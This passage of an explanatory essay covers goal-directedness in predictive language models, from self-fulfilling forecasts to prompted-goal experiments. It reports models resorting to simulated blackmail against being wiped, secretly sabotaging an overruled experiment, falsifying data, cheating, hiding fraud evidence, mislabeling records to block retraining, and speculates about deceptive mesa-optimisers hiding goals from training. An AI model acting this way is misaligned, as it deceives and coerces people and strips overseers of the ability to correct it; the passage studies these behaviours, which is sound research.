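| Model | First move, not asked to win | First move, asked to win | Second move, not asked to win | Second move, asked to win |
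|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| After one round | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| After two rounds | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Retraining made the model play better when asked to win. It also made the model play better when not asked, but only in games where it moved first, as in the retraining data. After two rounds of retraining, the model scored higher without being asked to win than the original model had when asked. Retraining had put part of the condition into the weights, because the model had learned to predict games that came mostly from a player trying to win. So retraining, the remedy for both errors, also makes a system less goal-agnostic, at least in the situations it trains on.

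These were small games with clear scores, and Douglas and colleagues leave tests on full-scale language models to future work. They suggest that removing these errors may be one reason further training on their own outputs makes language models more capable. They also suggest deliberately leaving the errors in place to keep a strong model from carrying out certain long and dangerous plans.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

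The model's prediction didn't affect which door the prize was behind, but many forecasts influence the outcomes they predict. According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), the property company Zillow's published house price estimates directly affect sale prices. The paper treats deploying such a model as itself an intervention.

Suppose a shop publishes a daily forecast of the chance that it will sell out of bread. If the forecast is at most 50%, customers come at their usual times and the bread has a 40% chance of selling out. If the forecast is higher, they rush to the shop and the chance is 95%. Forecasts of 40% and 95% are therefore both accurate. Each is a fixed point, a prediction that comes true once somebody has announced it or acted on it.

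The two forecasts get different scores, however. For a forecast of p and a true probability of q, the expected log loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The expected log loss is 0.67 when the forecast and the true probability are both 0.4, and 0.20 when both are 0.95, because a near-certain event is easier to predict. A forecaster that minimised its loss and could predict how customers would react would therefore announce 0.95 and cause a rush every day, even though it had no goal involving bread.

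Economists noticed this problem long before people worried about AI. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts, Oskar Morgenstern believed that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, three scholars replied that a forecast can equal the outcome it causes, as long as the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Otherwise, there may be no accurate forecast. For example, if drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam exceeds 50%, the true chance might be 20% after a high forecast and 80% after a low one. A system that corrected its forecast every day would keep alternating between 20% and 80%.

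Machine learning researchers have studied this as "performative prediction" since a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a two-step cycle in which developers fit a model to the data, and using the model then changes the data. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of solution. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is scored on the data that its own use produces. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss when all models are scored on the data that the stable model produced. In the bread example, both 0.4 and 0.95 are stable, but only 0.95 is optimal.

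An optimal forecast may not even be accurate. Suppose the true probability of an event is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the announced forecast. The only fixed point is 60%, since announcing 60% makes the event happen 60% of the time. Under another common score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, the expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1p, which falls as p rises. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 100%, but the event then happens only 80% of the time. Exaggerating adds some loss, but it also makes the event easier to predict, which reduces the loss by more.

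This example is typical. Both scores are proper scoring rules, so honest forecasts get the best expected score when they can't affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that when forecasts do affect the outcome, the best-scoring one is almost never a fixed point, under fairly mild assumptions. With two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as its designer likes, but the rule is impractical because it penalizes the same error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that degree of accuracy. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events, and constructs rules for yes-or-no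 questions that avoid this in a model with audits.

### When a predictor would steer

Whether a real predictor would move towards 0.95 depends on how its training uses the loss. Suppose the shop's system currently forecasts 0.4 and learns by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. After each day, it adjusts its forecast towards that day's result. On average, the adjustment is proportional to q − p, where q is how often the bread sells out and p is the forecast. This difference is zero at 0.4, so the system stays there. The lower loss at 0.95 has no influence, because each adjustment treats the result as fixed and doesn't compare the two forecasts.

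Suppose the system tries both forecasts on different days, and its training reinforces whichever led to the lower loss. Say it announces 0.4 on 70% of days and 0.95 on the other 30%, and each round of training multiplies each forecast's share by exp(−loss). The share of the higher forecast rises from 30% to 41% after one round and 52% after two, and eventually approaches 100%. This method steers because it credits the forecast with the orderly day it brought about. A company that ran two versions of a predictor and kept the one with the lower loss would also select for steering, even if it had trained each version by gradient descent.

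*Predictors as Agents*, a 2019 post by the pseudonymous researcher interstice, originally argued that ordinary prediction training was enough to make a predictor steer events. It imagines a powerful predictor that learns from a camera in an AI laboratory, where the staff read its predictions. Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and asks the predictor what she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. The post argued that the predictor would choose whichever future was easier to predict, and that a superhuman predictor might find far worse self-fulfilling predictions, such as a speech that made its listeners behave very predictably.

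Interstice later decided this argument was wrong and retracted it at the top of the post. Suppose the predictor gives future A a probability of 70% and future B 30%, and whichever one it announces comes true. A then happens 70% of the time, so the new data match the prediction and training does not push the proportions either way. The bread forecaster stays at 0.4 for the same reason. Training improves the predictor's picture of each future without making B more common, even if B is easier to predict. Interstice still expects the system to favour futures that are simple for it to learn, which might look strange, but the system would not be searching for a good score.

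Around the same time, Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wrote a story about an imaginary prediction machine called the Predict-O-Matic. In response, John_Maxwell (2019) argued in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* that such a machine would not make self-fulfilling prophecies by default. The machine's model of the world might include the Predict-O-Matic, but only as one more object. The machine also can't take its next prediction into account while still computing it.

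Several commenters disagreed. evhub argued that training favours simple networks, and that using the same machinery to predict and to represent the predictor is simpler than having two copies. Lukas Finnveden argued that if training takes place where predictions affect results, it will favour networks that find fixed points, because their predictions come true. He accepted that a model probably wouldn't do this if it couldn't influence its training data and its weights stayed fixed after training. That seems to be the right distinction, but finding fixed points is different from preferring the easiest one, and gradient descent rewards only finding them when it treats each result as given.

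Self-fulfilling prophecies may not require self-awareness either. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, John_Maxwell describes a machine that has a model of a predictor whose forecasts always seem to come true, but doesn't identify that predictor as itself. The machine predicts how people will react to the predictor's forecast, then revises the forecast to fit that reaction, repeating until the two agree.

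Language models mostly learn from text that they can't influence. Porby believes that this kind of training, on varied text with a score for every token, strongly pushes a model towards goal agnosticism, unlike training on rewards that are rare or come long after the action. The mechanics of training support this. If a training text reads "the murderer was the gardener", a model might predict "butler" instead of "gardener" because stories about butlers are easier to continue. It would score worse on that word and gain nothing later, because training then shows it "gardener" regardless of what it predicted. Scoring each token separately therefore doesn't reward a model for steering the text, though a network could still learn habits that its training didn't reward.

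The argument also weakens once a model's outputs enter its later training data, as they do when people post them online. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model retrained on its own text will confirm its own delusions. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining, under suitable conditions, leads to fixed points but does not favour those with better scores. The starting point determines which one the model reaches. In their example of a bank run, customers react to a published forecast, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. If we apply repeated retraining to their formula, a first forecast of 50% falls to 10%, and a first forecast of 70% rises to 90%. Both end points have the same expected log loss, even though the bank is probably safe at 10% and probably collapses at 90%. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves, for forecasts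 in general, that one can always find predictions that shape events and still pass strict tests of accuracy, but notes that such predictions are not always desirable.

Demski's comments under John_Maxwell's post describe how steering could arise even if no part of the predictor searches for ways to steer. In his example, a person often asks the machine what they are going to do, and then does it if they can see how, which makes them a little more predictable. The machine learns this pattern, especially the predictions that work well as suggestions, and the person's behaviour becomes more regular still. Demski attributes the optimisation to the person and the machine together. He adds that if the predictor comes to anticipate this process, some of that process will take place within the predictor's own calculations. A commenter on porby's *FAQ* raises a related concern, that people could accidentally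 lose control of a powerful goal-agnostic system even if nobody misuses it.

One proposed safeguard is to ask only about situations that the answer can't affect, such as what would happen if nobody ever read the prediction. This would work for the bread forecast, but it can't work for a scaffolded model, whose predictions are useful because the software carries them out.

### Actions as beliefs that make themselves true

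When a predictor in a scaffold confidently predicts that the next line will be a command to restart the server, that prediction usually causes the server to restart. A 2026 proposal uses this causal link to define actions and goals for a system that only predicts and has no reward or utility function. It assumes the predictor can represent its own beliefs and is connected to something that acts on them.

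On this account, an action is a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the predictor holds it. "I will pick up that glass of water" qualifies if believing it reliably leads the predictor to pick up the glass. Believing "I will be hydrated" also makes that belief more likely to be true, but only by leading the predictor to drink. To exclude such consequences, the definition includes only the smallest set of beliefs through which the predictor affects everything else. For the repair system, these would be beliefs about which commands come next.

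A goal is then an outcome that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions. Being hydrated is a goal because the person expects it and it won't happen unless they drink. The sunrise isn't a goal, since it doesn't depend on what they do. Freezing to death does depend on what they do, but it isn't a goal because they don't expect it. A working contact form is a goal of the repair system if the system expects the form to work again and that outcome depends on its commands. As in active inference, the expectation guides the behaviour that fulfils it.

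The definition seems too broad because it doesn't distinguish a goal from an expected side effect. Someone who drinks a litre of water expects to need a toilet later as a result, but that isn't why they drink. A beginner who expects to lose a chess game through bad moves isn't trying to lose. The definition needs a condition like the counterfactual half of our working test, which separates goals from side effects. The person would look for another drink if water stopped relieving thirst, but would keep drinking water if it stopped filling the bladder.

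It is also too narrow, as its author admits. Most Olympic athletes didn't expect to win a medal when they started training, so the medal would not have counted as their goal. The author presents this as a problem with long-term goals, but it also affects short-term ones. For example, a chess player who sets a trap in a losing position is trying to win but doesn't expect to.

The author tentatively suggests that a long-term goal works like a bias in favour of a belief. The athlete's belief "I will win an Olympic medal" would resist change so strongly that other beliefs, such as those about diet and exercise, would adjust to fit it. Similarly, the heating system in our earlier example turned on the heater only because it couldn't lower its expectation of 20 °C. The author has not yet worked out this idea mathematically.

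A predictor with such a bias would keep a belief that the evidence makes unlikely, so it would no longer be the ideal predictor porby describes. Accuracy alone wouldn't produce the bias either. If the athlete expects not to train, they don't train and win nothing, which confirms the expectation. If they expect to train every day, that also comes true. Both are fixed points, like the two bread forecasts, and something other than accuracy has to select the one that could lead to a medal. The author expects a language model's system prompt and post-training to supply biases of this kind.

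## Experiments that give language models goals by prompt

If a prompt can supply a goal, changing only the goal in the prompt should change what the model does. Researchers have tested this by putting language models in simulated offices, where they can send emails, edit files or trade shares. In our earlier notation, the experimenters hold the situation x fixed and vary the condition c. The models in these experiments had all been through post-training, so a model with no goal in its prompt may still have tendencies of its own.

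### With a stated goal and without one

In June 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, an Anthropic study that put models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional company. According to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), the model could learn from the emails that another AI system with different goals was about to replace it, or that the company was changing its strategy. In many cases, models defended their original goal by acting against the company, sometimes through simulated blackmail.

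The study also had a version of the blackmail scenario with no goal in the prompt. Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* ran a variant of this version 100 times per model. The prompt casts the model as Alex, an AI system at a consulting firm. Alex learns from emails that Kyle, an executive, will wipe it within seven minutes, that Kyle is having an affair, and that the chief executive is on a flight and can't be reached. The researchers also removed sentences that seemed to push the model towards scheming, such as one praising independence from its user. Gemini 3.1 Pro still sent the blackmail email in some runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused.

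So a model can resort to blackmail without anyone stating a goal. But the emails still describe someone who faces destruction, has a secret to use, and has very little time, so a predictor could infer that this character wants to survive. Gemini's post-training could also have given it some tendency to avoid being wiped. Removing the goal from the prompt doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

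Training affects the results. According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a stated goal on a larger scale. They built 400 workplace scenarios, each with a harmless short-term task, and added or removed four other elements: a long-term goal such as self-preservation, pressure to achieve it, hints about how to pursue it, and monitoring. They then measured how often five AI agents schemed, meaning that they covertly pursued a misaligned goal. Adding a long-term goal had the largest effect, sharply raising the rate of scheming for all five agents. The agents still schemed sometimes when all four elements were absent.

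How Ruan and colleagues chose their scenarios probably exaggerates the effect. They kept a scenario only if at least one model schemed in it when given a long-term goal and a light hint. This raises the overall rates of scheming and favours the condition with a goal, because the models had that goal during selection. The scoring may also exaggerate the effect. The automated judge counted reasoning about aims beyond the user's task as one sign of scheming, and an agent is more likely to reason about such an aim if the prompt gives it one.

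The other ingredients had less consistent effects. Pressure often led agents to reason about scheming without acting on it. Hints helped them act on such reasoning, though o1 and o4-mini needed detailed hints to scheme as often as Qwen models did with light ones. Telling an agent that someone would monitor its actions but not its reasoning increased scheming in several models.

A prompt can also change who the model is supposed to be. In an experiment in *The Artificial Self* (2026), an AI assistant with an assigned goal had to choose between a harmful action and being shut down. Changing the identity described in its prompt reportedly affected the outcome about as much as changing the goal did. This may be because the identity determines what the assistant counts as its own survival.

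The same kind of instruction can have opposite effects in different prompts. An unfinished draft, *Testing Scheming Drivers on Instrumental Convergence Evals*, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about topics such as evading shutdown and copying itself, with 760 samples per condition. Adding phrases about autonomy and long-term goals to a one-line prompt lowered the share of misaligned answers from 78.4% to 55.3%. Adding such phrases to a prompt about an executive assistant raised it from 39.5% to 49.5%. However, the phrases added to the one-line prompt were much blunter, and included instructions never to refuse a command and to achieve the goal "at all costs". Such language might suggest to the model that the user is trying to manipulate it, but a grader found that the model voiced this suspicion in only about a tenth of its answers, with or without the added phrases.

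### How hard a model works for its goal

A model may accept a goal and still make little effort to achieve it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and abilities for a given goal. This separates effort from skill, because a poor chess player who tries hard can be more goal-directed than a strong one who doesn't. Their measure is

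goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to choose two blocks to build the tallest possible tower, and it could measure the blocks' heights as often as it liked. Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and they would average 17 cm if the model measured as well as it can. Its goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.75.

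Finding out what the model could have done is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues tested it on each part of the task separately, such as estimating the height of a single block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had made only those errors.

Repeated measurement matters because each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. If one block is 10 cm tall and another is 9 cm, a single reading of each puts them in the wrong order about 23% of the time. Averaging nine readings of each block reduces this to about 1%.

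The experiments covered eight chat models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, with 30 random seeds per task and up to five blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that required measuring was too small to be sure it was real. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something afterwards than when it only had to estimate the height. Longer inputs did not explain the drop. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but took only one.

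The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness across the tasks, including one in which a tower collapsed and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues take this as evidence that goal-directedness is partly a property of the model and not just of the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well below its ability.

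Porby's account of the chess player suggests one explanation. If a model reproduces the level of play that fits a record, it may also reproduce the level of effort, and people doing a small chore with blocks don't usually measure each block nine times. Everitt and colleagues suggest that post-training may also have taught models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, aims that compete with the goal in the prompt. Their scores measure only how directed a model is towards the goal it was given, so a low score could come from weak motivation or from a rival goal.

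### Keeping a goal over a long run

A scaffolded model has to recover its goal from the record at every step, and the record fills up with other material. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how far models drift from their original goal as the record grows. They put four models in charge of a simulated share portfolio and told each one either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each available share served only one of the two goals. The models then received news stories and client emails containing arguments for the competing goal, but no direct instruction to switch to it.

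The drift score is the drop in the share of its budget that a model invests in the right companies when it is under pressure. If a model invests 80% of its budget correctly without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2. Each result is an average over 20 random seeds.

When the prompt only stated the goal, models told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal", and that it should completely ignore the other goal, almost eliminated the drift. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most from the plainly stated profit goal, with scores above 0.9, so lack of ability alone doesn't explain the drift. Emails were more persuasive when they appealed to helpfulness, for example by describing what pension funds needed, than when they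 bluntly demanded a change. This suggests that post-training had given the models concerns that the emails could appeal to.

Changing goals partway through was harder. In another test, models were prompted to pursue profits for a while as a means of reducing emissions later. GPT-4o mini often failed to switch back to reducing emissions after only 16 steps of pursuing profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens, and never invested in the wrong companies in 240 runs, though it sometimes failed to sell all the shares it had bought earlier. The other models were also better at no longer buying the wrong shares than at selling the ones they had.

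Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, the models drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

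The delusion that Ortega and colleagues described would have this effect. After dozens of profitable trades, the most likely author is someone who cares about profit, whatever the first paragraph says.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, using ten seeds and a prompt that stated the goal even more explicitly. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure.

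Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a portfolio after GPT-4o mini had managed it for 30 steps and drifted from the instruction to maximise profits, which was still at the top of the record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually made it worse. Versions that reason at length before acting did better. Those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. In this test, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to maximising profits, and only GPT-5.1 did so consistently across all the takeover tests.

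Menon and colleagues also changed the stored request partway through, as in the website example. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profits, they edited its original instruction to ask for low emissions and let it continue. The GPT and Gemini models switched straight away. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, so their past behaviour influenced them more than the edited instruction did. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched.

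Obeying the developer's instructions over a user's did not reliably protect a model from drift. Qwen3-235B followed the original instruction better than most models when a user directly contradicted it, yet it readily inherited drift from GPT-4o mini. Inheriting a record had a considerably different effect in a simulated emergency room, where models decided the order in which patients were seen, than it did in trading. The trading scores therefore don't give a general rate at which language models lose their goals.

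### Scenarios that suggest their own ending

Critics object that the scenario makes blackmail the obvious next step. In a story, an affair, a deadline and an unreachable boss would be included to set up the blackmail. A model that predicts how the story continues would send the threat even if neither the model nor its character cared about the outcome.

Google DeepMind's update gives this objection some direct support. The researchers read Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning in the Alex scenario, in 40 workplace tasks that pressured the model to act unethically, and in a guessing game. Gemini often recognised that a situation was artificial, but its rate of unethical behaviour was hardly lower in those runs. In one run, it wrote that the "solution" to the puzzle was "undeniably blackmailing Kyle".

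Gemini's behaviour depended on what kind of artificial situation its reasoning described. When it wrote that it was facing a trap meant to trick it into misbehaving, it avoided unethical actions. It behaved better than usual when it described a safety test, though it still sometimes misbehaved, and worse than usual when it described a puzzle, a test of its abilities or role play. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably behaved ethically in all three settings, so the scenarios don't force the same outcome on every model.

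These results show only an association, and the researchers don't claim to have causal evidence. Treating the situation as a puzzle may have led Gemini to misbehave, or something else about a run may have affected both its reasoning and its actions. Some of the reasoning was also confused. In one task, Gemini identified a "classic AI ethics test", then falsified the data anyway and called the puzzle clever.

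Researchers had mostly worried that models would behave better when they noticed a test, which would make the results understate the danger. Gemini's results mean that a test can also overstate the danger. But a tendency to treat situations as puzzles could also cause harm outside a test, if a real situation resembled a puzzle.

Small wording details can also signal what kind of scene the model is in. According to a reader's comment on *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, an automated investigator found that removing phrases such as "a powerful agentic AI" and "sandboxed environment" reduced sabotage. The executive-assistant prompt in the unfinished draft on scheming contains both phrases. With that prompt, 42% to 65% of Gemini's samples mentioned being in a test or a hypothetical scenario, compared with about 1% or less with the one-line prompt.

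Lynch and colleagues cast models as research agents at an AI laboratory that was about to remove a trained model's ability to report on its own internal states. According to the records in the scenario, the agent had already objected and the project lead had overruled it. The prompt never explicitly told the agent to stop the experiment. Over 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work 19 times and hid this 11 times. Of eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run, though all eleven sometimes interfered openly.

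Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test, more than any other model did. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to support a conclusion. Lynch and colleagues had also developed the scenario partly by trying versions of it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a version developed on other models might have produced a different ranking.

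Adding another option can also change the results. In DeepMind's guessing game, the model has 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024, and 30% of the "higher" and "lower" answers are wrong. Fifteen such answers provide only about a fifth of the information needed to identify the number, so an honest player will usually fail. The prompt asks the model not to cheat. When the researchers added that it could give up and explain why, Gemini cheated somewhat less over 30 runs, but still often. Gemini had probably cheated in the original version partly because the game seemed to offer no acceptable way to fail.

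### Separating a part from a pursuit

An agent trying to survive as Alex would blackmail Kyle, and so would a model completing a thriller. A better test would change the scenario so that the two would behave differently. For example, an experimenter could keep every dramatic detail but add an email showing that Kyle can no longer stop the wipe. An agent that wanted to survive would have no reason to threaten him, but a model completing a thriller might threaten him anyway. In another version, Alex could postpone the wipe by filling in a dull form. The agent should choose the form, which works as well as blackmail and carries less risk.

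The experimenter would also have to check that the model understood these changes. A model may fail to act on a goal because it lacks the ability, so *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests the agent's abilities first, then alters the environment in controlled ways. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour. The study also looks for information about the goal inside the network, which could help distinguish between internal processes that produce the same actions.

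In an experiment close to the test we need, Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. Some of the instructions were to help with experiments designed to distress AI systems, and others were to help with surveillance of citizens. The models only had to say whether Claude had complied, and the correct answer was always no. In one condition, the prompt said that developers would use records labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of the behaviour they showed. In a second, it said that developers would do this with records labelled "compliant". In a third, it left out the sentence about consequences.

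Each judge made 90 judgements per condition. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time when the correct label would have discouraged refusals, but only 3.3% of the time when the wrong label would have discouraged them. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6% and 16.7%, and it gave the wrong label 27.8% of the time when the prompt mentioned no consequence. The records and the correct answers were the same throughout, so the stated effect of the label must have changed the judges' answers. These judges therefore passed the counterfactual half of our working test, although nobody had given them a goal of protecting refusals.

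Part of the problem was that the question was ambiguous. Some judges reasoned that a model refusing a harmful request was complying with its developer's wider rules. A stricter definition that excluded this reading cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, largely because the model stopped giving a usable label in about three quarters of cases. Offering "decline to label" as an answer under the original definition had a similar effect. Wrong labels fell to 4.4% for Mythos Preview, to 16.7% for Opus 4.8 and from 82.2% to 26.7% for Sonnet 4.6. The Claude judges mostly declined, and none gave the correct label. The remaining wrong labels are harder to explain by a forced choice, and they fell to 3.3% or less when the consequence was reversed.

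Role play could explain even this result. The sentence about training changes the effect of the label, but it also makes the scene look like a story in which a developer is corrupting its own models, and a principled AI system in such a story would resist. One judge described the arrangement in its reasoning as "a sophisticated attack on the training pipeline itself". A character can respond to consequences, as the used-car dealer does when he adjusts his lies to each buyer. The experiment shows that the model and prompt together favoured an outcome, but not whether the model would favour it under other prompts.

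Researchers could find that out by looking for the same preference in settings that have little else in common. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, interfered in nearly every run to protect another model's ability to report on itself. But as a judge, it gave the wrong label in only 1.1% of cases where the correct one would have discouraged refusals, even though some of those refusals were about the welfare of AI systems. If the interference came from a concern for AI welfare that held across settings, we would expect more wrong labels. The laboratory scenario, with its record of ignored objections, is the more likely cause. However, the two tasks differ in many ways, and Lynch and colleagues chose the records for issues that Claude models care about.

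A single prompt can also produce agents with opposing aims. In another scenario, a founder closing his company asks an assistant to help with messages and files, which turn out to conceal a payment to himself. GPT-5.5 altered or created records to hide evidence against him in 13 of 20 runs. In another run, it disobeyed him and warned the investors. The prompt probably left open what kind of assistant GPT-5.5 should act as, so its role varied between runs. This seems more likely than GPT-5.5 having a fixed goal of concealing or exposing the fraud.

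Running the same scenarios on a model before and after post-training would separate the two remaining sources of a goal, the text of the prompt and post-training. If the earlier model, trained only on prediction, also changed its labels to protect refusals, the text alone would be enough to produce that preference. If only the later model did so, post-training must have contributed. The experimenter would need to present the task as a document that the earlier model could continue, and check that this model could label ordinary records correctly.

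## How training keeps goals out of a model or puts them in

Comparing a model before and after post-training is only informative if we know what goals the model has after pretraining. Porby argues that it has few or none, because training it to predict a wide enough range of text removes any preference that doesn't depend on the input.

### A chess player and an antichess player

In antichess, each player tries to lose all their pieces. The *FAQ* describes a hypothetical predictor trained on the games of both a chess player and an antichess player. Suppose, for illustration, that in a certain position the chess player gives away the queen 5% of the time and the antichess player 95% of the time. If the two games are equally common, the best prediction for a model that doesn't distinguish them is 50%, which gives an average loss of 0.69. A model that recognises the game and predicts 5% or 95%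 accordingly has an average loss of 0.20.

If some of the antichess player's preference carries over into ordinary chess, so that the model gives a 20% chance of losing the queen there, its training loss in those games rises from 0.20 to 0.29. On average, training then lowers the prediction in proportion to the gap between 20% and the true rate of 5%, while the antichess games keep the preference strong in antichess. The model ends up with both preferences, each tied to its own game.

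Porby then widens the training data to other games, players of every skill level, the rest of human writing, computer programs, and the logs of physical experiments. An unconditional preference would have to fit all these sources. If any given preference had a one in ten chance of fitting each new source, 1,000 preferences that fit the first source would shrink to 100 with the second and to one with the fourth.

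Real authors aren't independent in this way. Nearly all of them want to avoid pain, for instance, so a model trained only on human writing might keep a few preferences that people share. The programs and logs matter to the argument because most of them don't reflect such preferences.

The argument also fails for narrow training. Porby says that a predictor trained to copy one particular person in every situation would not be goal-agnostic, because the person isn't. A model trained only on chess moves is less clear. Its training doesn't determine what it does with other inputs, which leaves more room for an unconditional preference. Porby would still expect it to imitate chess players rather than maximise wins.

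### Giving up one prediction to improve the next

A desire to predict well could survive training on such varied sources, because it doesn't conflict with any of them. Porby answers that this desire would lead the model to make one prediction worse so that later ones are easier. When the training text is fixed, as in the earlier example of the butler and the gardener, the worse prediction is penalized and the later ones get no easier.

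Training could instead give a model a goal if it rewards the total number of correct predictions over an episode that the model can influence. For example, a chatbot might get one point for each word of a user's replies that it predicts correctly. If it loses one point by opening with a remark about the weather but gains five because the user's reply is more predictable, training reinforces the remark. The chatbot could then learn the goal of making conversations predictable.

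Most language models are transformers, which make some of their intermediate results at each token available to later tokens. Training adjusts those results to reduce the later losses too, so the network may use some of its computation at token 32 for something that helps only with the prediction at token 64. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby accepts that this might slightly weaken the prediction at token 32, but sees no sign that the resulting errors favour any goal. Porby suggests comparing transformers with simpler networks that compute each prediction separately.

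### Goals that training can't see

A network might have a goal and predict well during training only to keep that goal hidden. Its loss would be as low as an ideal predictor's, so training could not lower the loss by removing the goal. AI safety researchers call such a system a deceptive mesa-optimiser. A mesa-optimiser is an optimiser that forms inside a network during training.

Porby agrees that a network could work this way but doubts that prediction training would produce one. A goal that appeared early, before the model could hide it, would make some predictions worse, so training would weaken it. The more plausible route starts with a general planner that the network uses for most of its predictions. The planner's target would then have to switch from predicting text to something else, too quickly for training to reverse the change. Porby doubts that such a planner would form, that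 its target would change so fast, and that it would still predict text as well while pursuing the new target.

The last doubt depends on how much spare capacity the network has. In a network that needs all its capacity for prediction, a hidden goal takes up capacity that could reduce the loss, but in a larger network it might barely affect the loss. The *FAQ* acknowledges that the design matters, and gives the example of a network with so much spare capacity that an entire world of sentient beings lives between its input and its output. Porby expects tightly constrained networks to win out because they are easier to train. These are arguments about what seems likely, and porby would like somebody to try to produce a hidden goal in a small predictor.

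Training also doesn't determine how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in the data. Two networks could make the same predictions for every training text and differ everywhere else, like the two that learned different rules for heater settings. Porby expects a predictor's behaviour far from its data to become noise, except on scattered groups of inputs where it acts like one agent or another. Nothing in training would make these agents share a goal. That seems right for a predictor without a hidden planner, but even one of these agents could be dangerous to somebody whose input triggered it.

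*One path to coherence* considers what happens if a predictor starts out with slightly inconsistent preferences and something pushes it to become consistent. An enormous number of its preferences already depend on its input, so the simplest change is to make the rest depend on the input too. A preference for one state of the world would conflict with many of its other preferences. But competition for resources can have the opposite effect, because systems that act to keep their resources tend to survive, and an ideal predictor doesn't try to survive.

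### Looking for a goal in the errors

In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby proposes a test that, like Nordby's search with soft prompts, is meant to detect the bias that a goal would cause in a model's predictions. The experimenter cuts a real text in half, has the model write a new second half, and scores both versions with a reward function, such as how much money the main character ends up with. Over many texts, an ideal predictor's endings should get the same average score as the real ones.

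Suppose the main character ends up rich in 30% of 1,000 real stories and in 36% of the model's versions. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the model has some bias towards wealth. The bias might come from a goal, or the model might just be bad at writing about poverty. Porby sets no fixed threshold for the gap and suggests comparing it with the gaps for other reward functions. Nobody can test every possible reward function, but some goals are more plausible than others. An obvious one to check for is making the model's own later predictions easier.

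The test's main weakness is that a dangerous bias might be too small to find. If the correct probability at some choice is 50%, detecting a shift to 51% with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 samples, and detecting a shift to 50.1% takes about a million. A goal might also affect behavior only in rare situations. If a model pursues it in one conversation in a million, a sample of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including a case, but a billion conversations would contain about 1,000 such cases.

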